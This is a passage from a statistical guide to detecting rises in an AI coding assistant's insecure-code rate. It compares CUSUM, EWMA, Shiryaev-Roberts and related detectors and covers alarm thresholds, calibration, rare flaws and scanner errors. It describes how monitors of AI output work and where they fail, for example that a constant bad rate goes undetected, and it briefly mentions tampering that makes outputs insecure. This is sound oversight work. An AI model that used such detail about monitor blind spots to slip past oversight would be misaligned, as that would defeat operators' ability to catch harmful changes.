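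Suppose a team checks outputs in batches of ten and raises an alarm when a batch contains four or more insecure ones. Chance alone triggers this alarm about once in five million outputs. If an intruder's change makes half of all outputs insecure, and the change coincides with the start of a batch, the batch test needs about 12 outputs to detect it, while the CUSUM with h = 13.8 needs about 26. For a jump to 3%, the batch test needs about 68,000 outputs and the CUSUM about 1,050. The daily test with a limit of 22 is nearly as fast as the CUSUM for the jump to 3%, but it takes almost as long to detect the jump to 50%. The CUSUM detects both jumps acceptably fast with one setting.

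An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, uses all past marks but gives older ones less weight:

Eₙ = λXₙ + (1 − λ)Eₙ₋₁

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average Eₙ exceeds a limit. With a small λ, older outputs count for longer, which helps detect small, lasting rises. A large λ is better for detecting big jumps. Textbooks on factory quality control often recommend values between 0.05 and 0.3, which would work badly here. With λ = 0.1, a mark loses half its weight in under seven outputs, and at a rate of 3% the next flaw comes about 33 outputs later, when only 3% of that weight remains. Flaws this rare need a λ closer to 0.001, which halves the weight every 693 outputs. If the rate then jumps from 1% to 3%, the average passes 2% about 700 outputs later.

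The EWMA is easy to interpret because it estimates the recent insecure-code rate. Its operators don't have to specify p1, although they still need p0 to set the limit. Xie and colleagues give a version that averages log-likelihood ratios instead of raw marks, but for 0/1 data this changes only the scale. A disadvantage of the EWMA is that it has no floor at the normal level, so if a lucky stretch has pulled it below 1% when the change comes, it has further to climb.

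The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic resembles the CUSUM more closely. The CUSUM keeps the sum from the best starting point, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios from all possible starting points:

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × Lₙ, starting from R₀ = 0

Lₙ is the likelihood ratio of output n, which is 3 for an insecure output and 0.98 for a secure one. *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* explains the statistic Rₙ as a gambler's balance. Before every output, the gambler adds a dollar and bets the whole balance that the rate has risen. An insecure output triples the balance, and a secure one reduces it by about 2%. At the normal rate the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 1. After n outputs without a change, the expected balance is therefore n dollars, the amount the gambler has paid in. The balance then takes at least a million outputs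 on average to reach a million dollars, so an alarm at Rₙ = 1,000,000 satisfies the running example's requirement.

Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated the delays of both rules for measurements that follow a bell curve whose mean shifts. They set both thresholds to give an average run length of 10,000. In the table, an early change is present from the first observation, which is the worst case for both rules. A late change comes long after the start, when the monitor has restarted after many false alarms.

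| Shift in standard deviations | Early change, CUSUM | Early change, Shiryaev–Roberts | Late change, CUSUM | Late change, Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 7,227 | 4,713 | 3,961 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 684 | 531 | 516 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| 1.0 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

The CUSUM detects early changes faster and Shiryaev–Roberts detects late ones faster, but the difference is large only for tiny shifts. In the running example, a jump from 1% to 3%, each output provides as much information as an observation with a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations, which lies between the second and third rows of the table. In those rows, Shiryaev–Roberts is 8% to 13% slower than the CUSUM for an early change and 1% to 3% faster for a late one, so operators can choose either.

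These results assume that someone has calibrated each threshold separately. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) recommends Shiryaev–Roberts when operators know too little about normal behaviour to do this and therefore use the safe value of 1,000,000 for both rules. At the same threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM, because its sum over all starting points is never smaller than the largest term, which is what the CUSUM uses. It also still meets the false-alarm requirement.

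### When the raised rate is unknown

The scores depend on p1, which nobody knows in advance, but the test still works if the guess is wrong. With the scores for 3%, a true rate of 5% raises the sum by an average of 0.0355 per output and leads to an alarm after about 390 outputs, compared with about 335 for a CUSUM designed for 5%. At a true rate of 10%, the same scores lead to an alarm after about 150 outputs, compared with about 95 for a CUSUM designed for 10%. The sum tends to rise whenever the true rate is above 1.82%, but it rises very slowly when the rate is just above that level.

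The *generalised likelihood ratio*, or GLR, avoids the guess by searching over the raised rate as well as the starting point:

Gₙ = max over k ≤ n and p1 > p0 of [Zₖ(p1) + … + Zₙ(p1)]

Zᵢ(p1) is the score of output i when the raised rate is p1. For a stretch of m outputs with a insecure ones, the best-fitting rate is simply a/m, as long as this is above p0, and the sum becomes

a × ln((a/m) / p0) + (m − a) × ln((1 − a/m) / (1 − p0))

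In the hand-worked series, the 130 outputs from 318 to 447 contain 6 flaws, or 4.6%. Their total score is 4.56 when the test is set to detect that rate, and 4.06 when it is set to detect 3%.

Choosing the rate after seeing the data inflates the score even when nothing has changed. A single insecure output fits best with a rate of 100% and scores ln(100) = 4.6. Three in a row score 13.8 and trigger the alarm. At the normal rate, three in a row occur about once per million outputs, so this pattern alone accounts for all the false alarms allowed, and many other patterns also trigger the alarm. Shin and colleagues warn more generally that taking the maximum over the unknown parameter can invalidate the guarantee on false alarms. The operators have to raise the threshold, and capping p1 at a plausible value also helps.

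*Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) describes the GLR as a family of CUSUMs that run in parallel, one for each possible raised rate, and raise an alarm as soon as any of them reaches the threshold. With K candidate rates, adding ln(K) to the threshold is enough to preserve the false-alarm guarantee. For the five rates 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the threshold rises from 13.8 to 15.4. If the true rate is 3%, reaching the higher threshold takes about 120 more outputs, which makes the delay 12% longer than that of a CUSUM designed for 3%.

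Searching over every raised rate used to be slow, because the best starting point differs from rate to rate and a direct calculation has to revisit the entire history after each output. Romano and colleagues store one curve for each starting point, which shows its score at every raised rate, and delete curves that can never again be the highest. On average, only about ln(n) curves remain after n outputs, or about 14 after a million. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward and Eckley, 2023) reduces the average work per output to a constant. The GLR is therefore fast enough to use, particularly when scanning each output takes far longer.

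A *mixture* takes a weighted average over the candidate rates instead of a maximum. For each candidate p, the monitor keeps a CUSUM without the logarithm:

Mₙ(p) = Lₙ(p) × max(1, Mₙ₋₁(p))

Lₙ(p) is p/p0 for an insecure output and (1 − p)/(1 − p0) for a secure one. The monitor raises an alarm when the weighted average w₁Mₙ(p₁) + … + w_K Mₙ(p_K) reaches 1,000,000, where the weights w add up to 1. Shin and colleagues prove that such an average keeps the guarantee without requiring a higher threshold.

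The extra evidence the mixture needs depends on the weight given to the true rate. With five equal weights, the average reaches 1,000,000 by the time one of the five statistics reaches 5,000,000, so the mixture never raises an alarm later than the five parallel CUSUMs with their raised threshold. Operators who consider 3% the most plausible rate can give it half the weight. Detecting a rise to 3% then takes at most ln(2) = 0.69 of extra evidence, or about 50 outputs, but the monitor becomes a little slower for the other four rates.

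Shin and colleagues also give an upper bound on the average delay when the operators know only a range for p1. If the range is 2% to 20% and the true rate is 3%, the bound is about 1,680 outputs. If the operators know that the rate is 3%, the bound is about 1,260, and in both cases actual delays should be shorter.

One test of the approach used the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018. The monitor tested for an improvement of unknown size, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team. This is only one series, and the researchers knew in advance that it contained a change.

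A further option is to estimate p1 from the data as they arrive. Lorden and Pollak (2005), in *Nonanticipating estimation applied to sequential analysis and changepoint detection*, modify the Shiryaev–Roberts rule so that, for each possible starting point k, it scores output n with a rate estimated from outputs k to n − 1. Output n itself has to stay out of the estimate, since otherwise the gambler would see the result before betting and the game would no longer be fair. For a threshold A and an efficient estimator, the worst average delay is approximately

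(ln A + ½ ln ln A) / information per output

The second term accounts for not knowing the raised rate. With A = 1,000,000 it is 1.31, which adds about 100 outputs in the running example. Lorden and Pollak derived the formula for another kind of data and for very high thresholds, so this number is only a rough guide. Because flaws are rare, the first twenty outputs after a starting point may all be secure. The estimated rate is then zero, which makes a flaw appear impossible, so when the next one occurs, the evidence from that starting point drops to nothing. Lorden and Pollak's estimators can include a few imaginary earlier observations to prevent this.

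Their simulations suggest that a simple mixture is often good enough. They monitored a skewed measurement whose shape parameter is normally 1, set the average run length to 1,000, and compared a rule that continuously estimated the new value with a mixture of two values, 0.65 and 1.5. When the parameter rose to 1.25, the mixture took 94 observations to detect the change and the estimating rule took 106. When it rose to 3, far from either of the mixture's values, the mixture took 11.6 and the estimating rule 8.0. A mixture of 0.5 and 2 was faster for the large rise, at 7.6 observations, but took 150 for the small one. For a single insecure-code rate, a few well-spaced candidates should therefore detect a rise almost as quickly as more elaborate methods, provided that the lowest candidate is close to the smallest rise the operators want to catch.

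## Setting the threshold: detection delay against false alarms

Raising the CUSUM's threshold h makes false alarms much rarer and lengthens the detection delay only a little, so operators can usually set a high threshold. But the expected false alarm rate is calculated from an assumed normal rate of insecure code, and a small error in that assumption can make false alarms many times more frequent.

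### From threshold to delay

A CUSUM threshold of h guarantees an average run length of at least e^h outputs. This is because the gambler's balance in the Shiryaev–Roberts rule takes at least e^h outputs on average to reach e^h dollars when nothing has changed, and the CUSUM never raises the alarm before the balance reaches that amount.

After the change, each output adds the information per output to the sum on average, which gives

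detection delay ≈ h / information per output

In the running example, this is the delay of about 1,050 outputs calculated earlier. About 31 insecure outputs pass in that time, 21 more than at the normal rate.

If the operators tolerated a false alarm every 10,000 outputs instead, h would fall to 9.2 and the delay to about 700 outputs. They would get a hundred times as many false alarms and prevent only seven more insecure outputs per change. The table gives the same calculation for other requirements and converts the results to time for a large service and a small team.

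| Average run length | Delay in outputs | Extra insecure outputs | At 10,000 scanned outputs a day | At 200 scanned outputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | 14 | false alarm every day, delay 1.7 hours | false alarm every 50 days, delay 3.5 days |
| 100,000 | 875 | 17 | every 10 days, 2.1 hours | every 500 days, 4.4 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,050 | 21 | every 100 days, 2.5 hours | every 14 years, 5.2 days |
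| 10,000,000 | 1,225 | 24 | every 2.7 years, 2.9 hours | every 137 years, 6.1 days |

A limit of one false alarm per million outputs is sensible for the large service but stricter than necessary for the small team. If the small team allowed one per 10,000, the alarm would come almost two days sooner. Operators should therefore decide how many false alarms they can investigate in a year and calculate the average run length from that.

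The delay depends much more on the size of the rise than on the threshold. A jump from 1% to 1.5% provides only 0.0011 nats of information per output, so even a CUSUM designed for that jump needs about 12,600 outputs to detect it. The daily test with a limit of 22 needs about 20,000. The delay is also longer for rarer flaws.

### The shortest possible delay

In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden asked how short the delay could be for a given average run length. The delay depends on when the change happens and on the outputs before it, so Lorden used the *worst-case delay*, which is the average delay when both are least favourable. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes it as the longest average delay "guaranteed regardless of the behaviour" of the observations before the change. For a CUSUM, the least favourable case is a sum of zero when the change happens, because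 the alarm comes sooner if a few chance flaws have just raised the sum.

Lorden proved that, for a very long average run length γ, no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

ln γ / information per output

and that Page's CUSUM achieves this in the limit. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a historical account of Lorden's work, this was the first optimality result of its kind. In 1986, George Moustakides proved the stronger result that the CUSUM has exactly the shortest worst-case delay for every average run length, not only in the limit.

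Xie and colleagues call Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible history. Moshe Pollak proposed a milder measure, which takes the worst change point but averages over the histories that have not yet caused an alarm. The same lower bound holds for Pollak's measure, and the CUSUM also achieves it in the limit.

Both theorems assume the outputs are independent and the operators know the insecure-code rates before and after the change. They also cover only rules that use the marks and no other information. An operator who knows a new system prompt went live at noon can beat the bound by lowering the threshold that afternoon.

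### How loose the simple threshold is

The guarantee of e^h is only a lower bound on the average run length, and Shin and colleagues warn that it can be very conservative for a CUSUM. In the running example, the operators asked for an average run length of one million outputs, but the true figure is about 160 million. At the normal rate, a flaw lifts the sum from zero about once every 220 outputs, and the sum then has about a 1.4 in a million chance of reaching 13.8 before it returns to zero.

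Lowering the threshold to about 8.8 would still give an average run length of one million. The monitor would then detect the jump to 3% after about 620 outputs instead of roughly 1,000, and about 12 extra insecure outputs would pass instead of 20. Lorden's bound holds only in the limit of very long run lengths, so this shorter delay doesn't contradict it. When flaws are rare, the terms that the bound leaves out are still large at a run length of one million.

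Finding the lower threshold takes a simulation or an exact calculation. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, credits Brook and Evans with a 1972 method for computing the run lengths of a CUSUM exactly. For 0/1 marks with a known rate, either takes little computing time.

Operators who would rather not calibrate the threshold can use the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a threshold of 1,000,000. A single flaw triples the balance, so the balance at the alarm is between 1 million and about 3 million. The average run length must lie in the same range, which is close to the requirement. Detecting the jump to 3% then takes roughly 700 outputs.

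### If the normal rate is wrong

All these figures assume that the normal rate is exactly 1%. If the operators have set the scores for 1% and the true normal rate is different, the average run length changes to approximately

e^(ωh), where ω solves E[e^(ωZ)] = 1

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives this formula for a CUSUM with any kind of score, where Z is the score of one output and E is the average at the true normal rate. If the assumed rate is correct, ω equals 1 and the formula gives e^h again.

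Suppose the true normal rate is 1.2%. An insecure output still scores ln 3 and a secure one −0.0204, so the equation is

0.012 × 3^ω + 0.988 × 0.98^ω = 1

Using the unrounded ratio of 0.9798 for a secure output gives ω = 0.714. The average run length then drops from e^13.8, or about one million outputs, to e^(0.714 × 13.8), or about 19,000. An error of 0.2 percentage points therefore makes false alarms roughly fifty times as frequent. On a service that scans 10,000 outputs a day, they would come about every two days instead of every 100.

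The formula omits a constant factor, so the true average run lengths are longer than it gives. With the threshold at 13.8, the error in the normal rate cuts the average run length from about 160 million to about 5 million, which still meets the requirement. With the threshold at 8.8, the same error cuts it from one million to roughly 140,000, which is too short. The extra margin in the simple threshold of 13.8 therefore protects against errors in the normal rate, and operators should give it up only if they know that rate well.

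### How long to calibrate

Operators usually estimate the normal rate, p0, from a calibration period when they believe the assistant is behaving normally. The standard error of an estimate from n independent outputs is √(p0(1 − p0)/n). For 1,000 outputs at a rate of 1%, this is 0.31 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. Operators need about 38,000 outputs to get within 0.1 points of the true rate 95% of the time. Collecting that many takes the large service four days and the small team more than six months. Even an error of 0.1 points can make false alarms up to eight times as frequent by Itkin's formula.

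The assistant may change during a six-month calibration period. Anthropic made three harmful changes to Claude Code within six weeks. If such a change happens during calibration, the estimate mixes the rates from before and after it, and the monitor treats part of the deterioration as normal.

Long calibration is a familiar problem in quality control. In *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper‐sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2013) concluded that a CUSUM for 0/1 data may need a "very large, and often unrealistic" calibration sample when the normal rate of flaws is low. They recommend a Bayesian estimate of that rate, which combines the calibration data with prior knowledge and still works if the sample contains no flaws. If the required sample is impractically large, they advise monitoring a continuous measurement instead of a yes-or-no mark. For code,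 this could be a model judge's estimated probability that an output is insecure, provided the probability carries more information than the judge's yes-or-no verdict.

Averaging run length over many monitors can also hide the effect of estimation error. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated a CUSUM for normally distributed data, with a threshold that would give an average run length of 100 if the mean under normal conditions were known. When they estimated the mean instead, the run length varied substantially from one calibration sample to the next, even with 1,000 past observations. A few samples produced monitors that almost never raised an alarm, which pulled the average up, so adjusting the threshold to restore an average of 100 across all samples made short run lengths more common.

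Gandy and Kvaløy therefore choose a threshold that gives at least the required run length for 90% of calibration samples. They generate many artificial samples from the estimated distribution, re-estimate the normal rate from each, and calculate how much to raise the threshold to allow for errors in that estimate. In their simulations, the higher threshold increased the detection delay only modestly.

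A simpler calculation shows roughly how much longer detection takes for insecure code. If 10,000 calibration outputs contain 100 flaws, the operators can be about 90% confident that the true rate is below 1.13%. At that rate ω is 0.81, so a threshold of 13.8 / 0.81 ≈ 17 guarantees the run length of one million. The higher threshold increases the delay in detecting a jump to 3% from 1,050 to about 1,300 outputs.

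Some methods need no separate calibration period. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) splits the record at every possible change point and compares the share of 1s before and after. It uses Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of 1s as given and calculates how likely it is that so few of them would fall in the earlier part. This probability doesn't depend on the normal rate. The paper sets its thresholds by simulating a rate of 50%, which makes the test stricter than intended when 1s are rare. At a rate of 1%, a monitor designed for an average run length of 500 had an actual average of about 1,000. In the paper's simulations, the method performed comparably to a CUSUM that was given both rates.

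In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) calculate a Shiryaev–Roberts sum for every candidate normal rate and raise an alarm only when even the smallest sum has reached the threshold. An alarm therefore means that no constant rate explains the data well. They prove that, for high thresholds, the detection delay approaches the delay it would have if the rates were known, but only if the change comes late enough. If the assistant already writes too much insecure code when monitoring starts, no method of this kind can detect it, because a constant rate of 3% looks as normal as one of 1%. Operators still need a separate check that the initial rate is acceptable.

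### Guarantees under weaker assumptions

A real assistant's insecure-code rate is never exactly constant from hour to hour. Shin and colleagues' *e-detectors* extend the guarantee on the average run length to varying rates. An e-detector is a running number that starts at zero and never goes negative. While nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of outputs seen by then. An alarm threshold of 1,000,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least one million outputs, because the number is at least 1,000,000 when the alarm sounds.

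The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic and the CUSUM without its logarithm are both e-detectors as long as the probability that the next output is insecure, given all the earlier ones, never exceeds p0. If that probability is 0.8%, for example, the expected likelihood ratio is 0.008 × 3 + 0.992 × 0.98 = 0.996, which is below 1. On average, the gambler therefore loses slightly and the balance grows more slowly than the number of outputs. The probability can vary with the time of day or with earlier outputs, provided that it does not exceed p0.

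The software stays the same, but the operators now set p0 to the highest rate they consider normal, rather than the average rate. If they choose 1.2%, the guarantee covers every normal rate up to 1.2%. Each insecure output is then weaker evidence of a rise, so the delay in detecting a jump to 3% grows from 1,050 to about 1,430 outputs. This longer delay is a much smaller problem than having false alarms fifty times as often.

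Repeated flaws in one session break this weaker assumption too, because once a flaw has appeared, the chance of it appearing again is far above any sensible ceiling. Operators therefore still have to count each session once or model the repetition.

### Average run length and the chance of any false alarm

The average run length is a mean, so it can be high even when early false alarms are common. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first output half the time, and otherwise waits for two million outputs, has an average run length of about one million. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds a limit on the chance of a false alarm by any fixed time.

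Ramdas shows that e-detectors satisfy such a limit automatically. With a threshold of b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t outputs is at most t/b. For a threshold of one million, that probability is at most 1% in the first 10,000 outputs and 10% in the first 100,000. Ramdas also proves the converse for a slightly stronger condition, in which the monitoring period may depend on the data. Any rule that satisfies this stronger condition is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

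None of this limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, and a CUSUM that runs long enough is certain to raise one. Operators might want to limit that chance if an alarm automatically withdraws the assistant from thousands of users, and Shin and colleagues explain how. The gambler divides a single dollar among all possible starting points, with less for later ones, instead of adding a new dollar before every output. At the normal rate, the expected balance then never exceeds one dollar, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 1%.

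The gambler stakes less money on later changes, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. With the stakes Saha and Ramdas suggest, a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm gives a delay of about 1,850 outputs if the jump to 3% comes after a million outputs. If it comes after ten million, the delay is about 200 outputs longer. For a service that runs for years, a limit on the average run length is usually more practical, since operators can investigate an occasional false alarm and restart the monitor.

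### Tests on language models

Two studies from 2026 tested sequential detectors on language models, and in both the detectors performed much worse than expected from theory. The reasons for the poor results are relevant to monitoring insecure code, although neither study monitored it.

Itkin wanted to detect when a model starts to invent facts in the middle of an answer. The data were 2,700 answers in which people had marked any invented passages, and 943 contained at least one. For each token (a word or word fragment), the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the probability the model had assigned to it. Itkin estimated the information at 3.5 per token, so with an average run length of 100 tokens, Lorden's bound is ln(100) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens.

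A CUSUM that assumed the 33 measurements were independent and normally distributed took an average of 41 tokens to catch a passage. A CUSUM combined with a neural network that learned the score from examples took 11.5. These averages exclude missed passages, and the neural network caught only 24% of all passages. When Itkin counted each missed passage as the longest delay possible in that answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

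Most of the gap between 1.3 and 11.5 tokens came from the network's score, which carried only 0.78 of information per token. At that rate, the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to the shortness of the delay. The formula treats the scores as independent, but those of neighbouring tokens are strongly correlated. The usual correction for correlation predicts about 126 tokens, which is far too many, because it holds only for long delays and the detector usually raised its alarm before the correlation had died away. The bound of 1.3 tokens is also uncertain, because it uses an information estimate of 3.5 from the same bell-curve model that performed so badly. Another estimator gave 2.8, which would raise the bound to 1.6 tokens.

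A monitor for insecure code avoids part of this problem. It marks each output 0 or 1, and a single rate fully describes the distribution of those marks, so the operators cannot choose the wrong shape. They can still get the rate wrong or overlook correlation between outputs. Detection delay also matters less for them, because a harmful system prompt stays in place until someone removes it. Itkin's invented passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so many ended before a detector could respond.

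The second study, Şenol's *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), tested for a decline in accuracy over a conversation. Şenol gave three models 48 maths problems in instalments, with or without their own earlier replies. Keeping the replies lowered the share of correct final answers from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Şenol then arranged the completed sessions in a sequence that switched conditions at session 49 and ran several detectors on it, including a CUSUM.

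The best detection rate of any configuration was 0.067, barely better than chance given that the thresholds allowed a 5% false alarm rate. The detectors used measures of quality that a deployed system could calculate without knowing the correct answer, such as whether the reasoning contradicted itself and whether repeated answers resembled one another. In several cases these measures improved while accuracy fell, because the models repeated the same mistake coherently, and no threshold can correct for that. The equivalent for code would be to monitor whether programs compile and pass their tests, which a program with an SQL injection flaw can still do.

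In a second experiment, Şenol used conversations of 100 turns, and accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within the first twenty. This was too soon for the detectors to establish a normal level, and accuracy also collapsed in the conversations meant to serve as the stable baseline. Short streams also made detection harder. In simulations with an initial accuracy of 80%, monitoring a single conversation gave an 80% chance of detection within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Combining six conversations reduced the required drop to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. A monitor that combines the outputs of all users can therefore detect much smaller drops than one that watches a single conversation.

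Şenol also points out that a few streams without alarms are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no alarm in 12 stable streams, its chance of a false alarm per stream could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. In the running example, operators would have to observe about three million outputs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the average run length is at least one million. This would take the large service 300 days, so operators have to rely on calculation and simulation instead.

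Checking that the monitor can raise an alarm at all is much easier. One of Şenol's detectors never raised one, because its code omitted a term from the threshold formula. Another setup could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. Operators can catch such mistakes by replaying stored outputs, with enough secure ones replaced by known insecure ones to bring the insecure rate to 3%, and checking that the alarm usually goes off within the expected thousand or so outputs.

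## Rare vulnerabilities, scanner errors and alarms that are usually false

The running example makes detection look easier than it is. It assumes that the scanner makes no mistakes and that 1% of outputs are insecure, although the worst flaws may occur in only one output in 1,000 or 10,000. Even a monitor that handles both problems will raise mostly false alarms if real changes are rare enough.

### How rarity lengthens the delay

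When a flaw's rate triples, the information per output is roughly proportional to the flaw's normal rate. With the threshold at 13.8, detecting a tripling therefore takes about ten times as many outputs for a flaw that is ten times rarer.

| Normal rate | Raised rate | Delay in outputs | At 10,000 scanned outputs a day | At 200 scanned outputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1,050 | 2.5 hours | 5.2 days |
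| 0.1% | 0.3% | 10,650 | 1.1 days | 53 days |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 106,600 | 10.7 days | 1.5 years |

In every row, about 32 insecure outputs pass before the alarm, 21 more than normal. When flaws are rarer, the same number of extra flaws reach users, but over a longer time. The small team's assistant will have changed many times over 1.5 years, though, so the evidence for an alarm would come from several versions of it.

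A threshold of 13.8 is much stricter than necessary for rare flaws. At a normal rate of 0.01%, a million outputs contain only about 100 flaws, and a threshold of about 4.1 is enough for an average run length of one million. The delay then falls from 106,600 outputs to about 28,000. At a normal rate of 0.1%, the threshold can be 6.4, which cuts the delay from 10,650 outputs to about 4,500.

These lower thresholds are safe only if the operators know the normal rate well, which is hardest for rare flaws. To estimate a rate of 0.01% to within a tenth of its value 95% of the time, they need about 3.8 million outputs, which would take the large service more than a year.

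### Charts for rare events

A daily percentage is a poor measure of a rare flaw. Suppose a team scans 200 outputs a day and the flaw normally appears in 0.1% of them. On 82% of days the scanner finds nothing, and on most other days it finds one flaw, which makes the percentage 0.5%. If the rate triples, the scanner still finds nothing on 55% of days. A Shewhart chart with the usual limit of three standard deviations above the average raises an alarm at two flaws in a day. At the normal rate, this happens by chance about once every 57 days, compared with about once every 740 days if the counts followed a bell curve.

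The results also depend heavily on the batch size. With batches of 90 outputs, the same rule raises an alarm at a single flaw, so a false alarm occurs about once every 1,000 outputs. With batches of 100, the alarm requires two flaws, and false alarms are twenty times rarer. *Surveillance of Negative Binomial and Bernoulli Processes* (2011), a dissertation that reviews charts for such processes, concludes that percentage charts are unreliable when defects are extremely rare.

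The CUSUM needs no batches because it updates after every output. Statisticians call this version the Bernoulli CUSUM, since a Bernoulli trial is an observation with two possible results. In 1999, Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that it detects changes substantially faster than a Shewhart chart of grouped items, and that it also outperforms a CUSUM of batch totals, which ignore where in the batch the flaws fell.

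Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, compared how quickly a Shewhart chart and a Bernoulli CUSUM detect rises in slightly correlated data. For a rise from 1% to 3%, a Shewhart chart with batches of 100 needed 537 observations and the CUSUM needed 322, when both averaged about 17,000 observations between false alarms. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, a Shewhart chart with batches of 400 needed 3,119 and the CUSUM 2,161. The Shewhart chart detected very large rises much faster if it raised the alarm as soon as a batch contained enough flaws, instead of waiting for the batch to finish. For a rise from 1% to 50%, this cut its delay from 57 observations to 10, about the same as the CUSUM's.

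Another way to monitor rare flaws is to count the outputs between one flaw and the next. These gaps get shorter when the flaw rate rises. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that a CUSUM of the gaps is equivalent to the Bernoulli CUSUM, because the gaps and the 0/1 marks contain the same information. In the running example, a gap of g secure outputs followed by a flaw changes the sum by 1.099 − 0.0204g, so a gap shorter than 54 raises it. At a normal rate of 0.01%, a gap shorter than about 5,500 raises it.

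Simpler charts test each gap separately and lose much of this advantage. At a normal rate of 1%, a chart that raises an alarm after one short gap cannot meet the running example's requirement, because even two insecure outputs in a row occur by chance about once in 10,000 outputs. At a normal rate of 0.01%, a chart that raises an alarm after any gap of up to 100 outputs has an average run length of about one million outputs. After a threefold rise, it takes about 113,000 outputs to raise an alarm, four times as many as a CUSUM with the same average run length.

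Some charts raise an alarm only after several short gaps in a row. Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008), in *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, tested this approach, known in health surveillance as the sets method, and found the Bernoulli CUSUM faster in all but a very few cases. According to *Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* (2003), if a gap chart is also designed to detect improvement, its average time to an alarm can at first get longer as a process deteriorates. This happens because a slight deterioration removes alarms for unusually long gaps faster than it adds alarms for short ones. A CUSUM designed to detect only increases avoids the problem.

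### What a stretch without flaws means

Operators who find no flaws in n outputs can still put an upper limit on the true rate of flaws, p. The chance that all n outputs are secure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. By this *rule of three*, the true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding no flaws in 100 outputs gives a limit of about 3%, but lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 outputs with no flaws.

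Using the upper limit as an estimate of the rate can make a flaw seem more common than it is. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes how regulators apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, and warns that it can make some of them look more frequent than they are. The same can happen with a calibration sample for an assistant. If 1,000 outputs contain no flaws, the upper limit is 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.01%, operators who used 0.3% as the normal rate would overestimate it thirtyfold, and their monitor would not detect a tenfold rise.

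The rule also assumes that the scanner finds every flaw. If it finds only a third of them, the limit on the true rate is three times as high.

### Why repeated flaws matter more

When flaws are rare, a CUSUM is especially prone to false alarms from repeated flaws, because each one adds so much to its total. Mousavi and Reynolds studied the effect of correlated observations on a CUSUM with an average run length of about 29,200 at a normal rate of 1%. The average run length fell to about 18,500 when a flaw raised the chance of a flaw in the next observation to 6%, and to about 7,000 when it raised that chance to 21%. The overall rate stayed at 1%, so all the additional alarms were false.

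They also built a CUSUM that takes the previous observation into account. In the stronger of these two cases, with both thresholds reset to give an average run length of about 16,800, it detected a rise to 3% after 350 observations, compared with 426 for the ordinary CUSUM. Resetting the threshold therefore restores the false alarm rate but slows detection, and modelling the repetition recovers some of that speed. However, the model accounts only for the immediately preceding output, and an assistant can repeat a flaw throughout a session.

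### How scanner errors hide a rise

A scanner with errors flags some insecure outputs and some secure ones, so

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

where p is the insecure-code rate. Suppose that the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate 5%. At the normal rate, the scanner flags 0.8 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.75% of outputs. After the rate triples, it flags 0.8 × 3% + 0.05 × 97% = 7.25%. An insecure output used to be three times as likely after the change, but a flag is only 1.26 times as likely. The delay grows from about 1,050 outputs to about 7,200, and the number of extra insecure outputs that pass before the alarm rises from 21 to about 144.

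The table separates the two kinds of error. Its last two rows use the error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari's test.

| Scanner | Flagged before and after | Share of flags that are real, before and after | Delay in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1% and 3% | 100% and 100% | 1,050 |
| Sensitivity 80%, no false positives | 0.8% and 2.4% | 100% and 100% | 1,320 |
| Sensitivity 100%, false positives 5% | 5.95% and 7.85% | 17% and 38% | 4,690 |
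| Sensitivity 80%, false positives 5% | 5.75% and 7.25% | 14% and 33% | 7,200 |
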